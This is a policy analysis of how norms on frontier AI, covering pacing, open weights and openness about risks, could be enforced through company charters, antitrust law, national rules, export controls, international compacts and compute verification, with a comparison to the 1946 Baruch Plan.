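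OpenAI had another defence that the jury did not need to consider. Its lawyers argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They also pointed out that the non-profit had a stake worth about $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. That is a fair answer to the claim that the charity ended up with nothing, but it doesn't show that it got as much as the founders had promised. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

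The deadline for suing is a serious obstacle for anyone who relies on a promise like this. OpenAI changed in steps over several years. A donor can't yet show much harm after the first step, but may miss the deadline by waiting for later ones. Musk runs a rival AI company, and OpenAI's lead trial lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as Michigan Public (2026) reports. But few others have both the money and the motive to bring such a case.

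### Anthropic's trust after the flotation

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission. The trust was designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They would choose their own successors and gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. They could replace directors who neglected safety, but they would not run the company or approve each release.

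OpenAI's Foundation has much the same power over its company's board. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, it also owns a large part of the company and so has a financial reason to want it to grow. But the Foundation is a charity, which gives attorneys general a clear right to step in. By Anthropic's 2023 account, the company and certain large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the terms of its trust, but the public could not.

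Going public made Anthropic's trust safer from outside investors. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The founders' special share now carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so public investors could not use such a rule on their own. The founders and investors together might still be able to, and both could have reason to if the trustees tried to hold back a very profitable model. OpenAI's experience in 2023 also suggests that the trustees would find it hard to remove a popular chief executive, whatever their legal powers.

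Delaware law also lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to balance profit with the public mission. At Anthropic's offer price, that meant about 24,100 shares. But shareholders who want more attention to profit can sue under the same law, and directors have wide discretion over the balance.

Anthropic sometimes holds back voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that he hopes to make its latest voluntary measures more formal. Until then, they depend on the judgement of the people in charge. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to leaving the pace of AI to the industry, and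 notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

### When an agreement becomes a cartel

A company that would lose too much by slowing down alone might want to agree on a slowdown with its rivals. American antitrust law makes this risky because it forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and a promise between rivals to produce less is a standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June.

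On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies that run these services. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), their case relies largely on the public support that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had given Amodei's first essay on pacing six days earlier. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint, as quoted by Huamani, says the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

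Several executives saying they like an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, and rivals may lawfully reach the same decision separately. But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and a public proposal followed by public acceptances could look like one. Good intentions might not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society said, price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

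Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Whether the companies need a waiver depends on what they want to do. Agreeing on a maximum speed is much harder to defend than hiring evaluators, publishing safety research or pausing training, which each company can do without an agreement. OpenAI had already paused training on its own.

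Antitrust uncertainty may also discourage cooperation unrelated to slowing down. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says American companies are failing to work together to stop foreign rivals from distilling their models, although they share an interest in doing so. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how labs can collaborate on safety standards.

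A formal exemption from antitrust law would provide that clarity, but it could also protect an ordinary cartel, since companies that meet to discuss safety can easily discuss prices or release dates too. Guidance from regulators would be harder to abuse, but it would mainly cover the government's own plans, and private customers could still sue, as the four companies' subscribers did. Congress could limit such suits, and a 1984 law already reduces the damages that registered joint research ventures face. That makes joint safety research one of the easier items on Bostrom's list to carry out. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI would be one of the hardest, because two of the leading developers would be agreeing to combine into one.

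## How governments and international agreements could enforce a norm

A government can apply the same rule to every developer in its territory, so no company has to fear that it alone is holding back. Companies also avoid antitrust problems because they don't have to make an agreement with each other. But developers can move abroad, and a single country that allows open weights can undo a ban on them everywhere else.

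### What a state can act on

| What the state controls | What it can enforce | How a developer could escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | Mainly closure or a slowdown, but also openness if public computing comes with a duty to publish | Rent computers abroad, buy smuggled chips, or wait until the same model takes less computing |
| Release of weights | Closure, by requiring a licence first, or openness, by requiring publication | Publish from another country, or keep the best model for internal use |
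| Public purchasing | Either, by choosing what to buy | Sell to private customers |
| Company law and tax | Mainly benefit sharing | Move the company's registration or its profits |
| Disclosure duties | Openness about risks and capabilities | Stay out of the market, or delay the sale of a model |

Chips are physical, expensive and hard to hide in large numbers, and the United States already restricts sales of its best ones to China. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), these controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. But a shortage of chips doesn't stop anyone from publishing weights, and may encourage it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes open release as partly a response to China's lack of computing power. Foreign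 customers can then run the models on their own chips.

A rule that applies above a fixed amount of computing also weakens with time. Suppose a state requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and wouldn't need a licence.

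Governments can support open models by buying them, without forcing anyone to publish. Hedlin wants American agencies to prefer secure, capable American open-weight models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Under his proposed commitment to buy such models, the government would pay only on delivery, so a developer that missed the safety standard would get nothing. A company that earns far more from private customers could ignore the offer.

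Governments could use taxes to share the benefits of AI without changing who has the technology. Taxes are easier to enforce than a voluntary pledge, but companies can book profits from software in low-tax countries. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum tax for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from two of its main rules. Tax revenue also goes to the country that collects it, so someone in Azerbaijan would get nothing from an American tax on AI unless Congress decided to spend some of the money abroad.

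### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets developers choose whether to publish a model's weights, but it places fewer duties on some who do. Any provider of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about its design and use, doesn't have to keep the documentation for regulators or give the information to companies.

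The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, although that protection is of little use once anyone can download the weights.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. Llama 3.1's largest version had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. Muse Spark Open has only 42 billion active weights, so it would cross the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. A developer can therefore build a very large model and stay below the threshold by using fewer active weights, though the European Commission can also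 designate a model as risky on other grounds.

Many of the best-known open-weight models probably don't qualify for the exemption. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that charge for use or require large users to get separate permission, as those of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open do.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that it recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand and on telling users about the risks. Mistral committed to the code, while Meta refused to sign it. The Act is binding whether or not a company signs, and it allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

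The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Anthropic could comply by switching off a service. Zhipu could remove GLM-5.3 from its website, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

Developers can also avoid the Act by staying out of the European market. When Meta released the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 in 2024, the licence gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still find copies of the weights, but they couldn't legally build on them. In that case, European rules may have reduced legal access to the model in Europe without making it harder for criminals to obtain.

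### American policy before June 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration made the American government's first attempt to control model weights, a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the rule exempted any model whose weights were already public. The Commerce Department thought the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, so each release of a stronger open model would have exempted more closed ones.

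This let developers avoid the rule by publishing their model weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries with limited access to American technology would have a reason to turn to open-source development. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Its AI Action Plan, published that July, left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, for example by helping startups and academics get computing power. It also treated open models as a way to spread American technology and values around the world. The plan therefore supported open release in the national interest, which is narrower than Bostrom's common good.

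### The June 2026 order and export controls

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together on software flaws. Just Security pointed out that the order created no mandatory licensing, and argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have done so without an existing or new law authorizing it.

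On 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The company restored them on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

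The episode shows how much more control a state has over a closed service than over published weights. One letter was enough to cut off every customer's access to two of the world's best models. Lawfare calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The next day, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. The US control was meant to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners, but it also gave them a good reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off.

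Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the "voluntary" programme was really compulsory preapproval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion. According to the Center, the administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* still treated basic features of the arrangement as unsettled.

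A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order, even if the request is called voluntary. But a secret framework is a poor way to enforce a norm, because developers can't tell in advance what they must do and the public can't check whether officials treat competitors alike. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. A secret framework also doesn't reassure a rival country, which has no way to know what American companies have agreed to.

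### Licences for open weights

A government that wants to keep a model's weights private has to act before they are released. A licence tied to the user's identity wouldn't work after release, and Just Security argues that making developers check who downloads an open model would destroy what makes access open. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

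Governments may be able to enforce a norm through the companies that host large models. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Most people who use a model that large rely on a company with a data centre, and a state could require that company to watch for misuse. This would miss anyone who can afford the hardware to run the model themselves. It would also work less well for smaller models such as Muse Spark Open, which already runs on high-end desktop computers.

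An American licensing law would probably be challenged in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read weights the way they read source code, so the precedent may not cover them. The precedent gives stronger protection to scientific papers and code, which Bostrom worried about most near the end of the race.

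Governments can regulate open-weight models without banning them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems right in principle, but the same test could have different results because a developer of a closed model can rely on monitoring to pass, while a developer of an open one has to show that the model is safe without it.

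### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the accord's voluntary commitments cover ordinary systems too. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

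The accord's deadlines concern how companies check their own work, not whether they should publish model weights. They cover three leading sellers of closed models, and also Meta and Nvidia, which publish some of theirs, but not Moonshot or Zhipu. Auditors who do their job well could supply some of the trust that a pledge between competitors lacks. But each company hires its own auditor, and may do so a month before there are any common standards to audit against. A company that misses the deadline could face embarrassment or lose government business, but the accord doesn't impose a fine.

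### Chinese models in American companies

The Republican chairs of two House committees addressed the cross-border problem in a report on 20 November 2026. They found that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The Record reported that their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

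A model that an American company runs on its own machines doesn't need to send data to China. The better reason for caution is that the model might contain undiscovered faults or deliberate weaknesses, and that companies may struggle to replace it. Barring it from power stations and defence contracts would address much of that risk but do little about misuse, because hackers can use the model without a federal contract. The chairs want more American open models, so their report is about whose weights people use and gives little support to a general norm of keeping models closed.

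### Why China permits open release

China's rules for AI services, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules mainly covered issues such as content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less coverage of the dangers of advanced models. Beijing had several reasons not to restrict open release. Cheung and Wang explain that open weights make up for scarce computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. A free model also wins foreign users. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese telecoms companies first entered poorer countries, which then came to depend on them.

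Chinese officials also appeal to something like the common good. They present open models as a global public good, according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. But that same month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026).

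On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It also covers large models that exceed 10²⁶ training operations or 2 trillion weights, or rank among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 exceeds the weight limit.

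An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said open-source technology would get automatic licences and technology already public would fall outside the rules. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission for open release and overseas licensing, Stan reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). MiniMax's registration includes some models it has not yet released, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026).

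The Chinese draft and the American order against Anthropic treat hosted models in opposite ways. In June, the Commerce Department counted a foreigner's use of Claude over the internet as an export. The Chinese proposal would count sending a restricted model abroad to run on local machines as an export, but not access through an app or a programming interface. If Beijing withdrew the automatic licence for open-source releases, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to sell closed services instead.

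*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a possible turn away from open weights. In August, Cheung and Wang had already described a move towards tiers, with free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that by April some Chinese labs had begun to keep their newest weights private.

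Webster (2026) observed in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that people had predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1, yet the open releases kept coming. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft appeared. The evidence so far points to more state control over what companies release, and much less clearly to an end of open release. The hardest case for the new rules will be a general model that also writes good attack code.

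### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an international agreement before passing a law of its own. In November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
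- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims involve openness about risks, which Bostrom favoured. The last aim could justify limits on open weights, but the announcement doesn't mention such limits. Omitting them may make agreement easier, since China and the United States both want to spread their own open models, but it also postpones the most divisive question.

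AISI will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes pressure from parliament for stronger rules at home in the meantime. Waiting for other countries avoids driving developers away, but Britain can't yet point to a working law as a model.

Earlier diplomacy produced little that anyone could enforce. A declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI for the public and had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. Özcan and colleagues add that it didn't distinguish advanced AI from other kinds. The two leading countries, the United States and China, have made some progress since then. AsiaOne reports that by October 2026 they had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and had set up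 a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI.

### Checking declared computing power

An agreement not to publish weights would need little inspection. An agreement to slow down, not to train models above a certain size, or to publish everything would require somebody to find out what happens inside data centres.

Countries could begin by declaring their large data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, electricity use and satellite pictures. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that during real training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take:

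| Chips | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100,000 | About a month |
| 10,000 | About ten months |
| 1,000 | About eight years |

Inspectors could therefore leave very small sites alone, at least until training became more efficient. A site with 10,000 chips is harder to deal with because its electricity use wouldn't reveal its purpose. It would use about 14 megawatts, which is not unusual for an ordinary data centre.

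A treaty that relied on sales records to count chips would miss a large number of smuggled ones from the start. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A developer with 140,000 chips in one place, each as fast as an H100, could finish the run above in three weeks, though the smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners.

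Computing records might also help to enforce openness. If a company reported using ten times as much computing for training as its published models required, inspectors would have reason to ask about the rest. The company might truthfully answer that the rest went to failed experiments, so the records alone could not prove that it had a secret model.

### Inspecting data centres

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what declared chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the record. They could also repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the resulting weights matched those the developer had reported.

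Inspectors could check a random sample of a developer's chips instead of every one. If the developer used a tenth of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of *n* chips would include at least one of those with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so 44 chips would give a 99 percent chance. If it used only 1 percent, inspectors would need about 460. Sampling wouldn't detect a run on chips the inspectors don't know about.

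Parts of the method work on a small scale. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023) tested ways of checking a training record on GPT-2 and other small language models, and caught many kinds of false record. Nobody has shown publicly that this works for a frontier model whose developer has a state's help in cheating. The inspector also has to handle the data and weights, which a closed developer wants to protect. The two sides might need a secure computer that both trust to do the comparison and report only the result.

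Chips can already do some of the reporting needed to enforce an agreement. Recent Nvidia chips can produce a signed statement of what software they are running, and in 2025 the company built optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long signals take to reach it. But in October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract the secret keys used to sign such statements, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The statements may still reassure a company that rents computers, but a country has much less reason to trust them when a rival controls the servers.

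### Disclosing capabilities but not methods

Testing a model's abilities is the best-established part of verification. Evaluators can give a model tasks and examine the answers without seeing its weights, data or training code. AISI and the American testing centre CAISI already do this with models from several companies. They could tell other governments only whether a model exceeded an agreed limit, which would reveal less to competitors than a full set of scores.

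Evaluators also need to know they have tested the right model. A developer could show them a weak version and run a stronger one in private. To prevent a swap, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal what is in it. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that a particular answer came from the model with that fingerprint. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights, and a useful evaluation may need thousands of answers.

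These methods could show that a company tested the model it is selling, but not that it has no other model. To rule out other models, evaluators would have to combine their tests with the checks on computing power, and no two rival states have yet tried this on each other's frontier data centres.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. It would also develop peaceful uses and share the knowledge. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining secrets. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could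 veto it.

The plan combined several ideas that people now propose separately for AI. The dangerous technology would stay closed, the benefits would go to everyone, and the science would become more open as the controls improved. The United States had already published a general account of how it built the bomb, but kept much of the engineering secret.

The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first and discuss inspection later. It also refused to lose its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The same dispute over who moves first could easily arise with AI. China might want the United States to lift its chip controls before it stopped Chinese companies from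 publishing weights, while the United States might want the releases to stop first.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in what inspectors would have to control. Bomb material comes from mines and large plants, and a country that gives some away has less left. Chips are similar in that respect, but private owners already use millions of them for ordinary work, so an international authority couldn't take them over as easily as a few uranium mines. A trillion model weights fit on a portable drive, and a country can give copies to everyone and still have them.

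An AI agreement would also involve a different bargain from the one proposed in 1946. The United States then had a monopoly on atomic weapons and could offer to give it up. Private companies in two countries have comparable AI models in 2026, and neither government could offer the other anything as valuable. The United States could also have dismantled every bomb it had. An AI agreement could stop the release of the next model, but copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain on computers all over the world.
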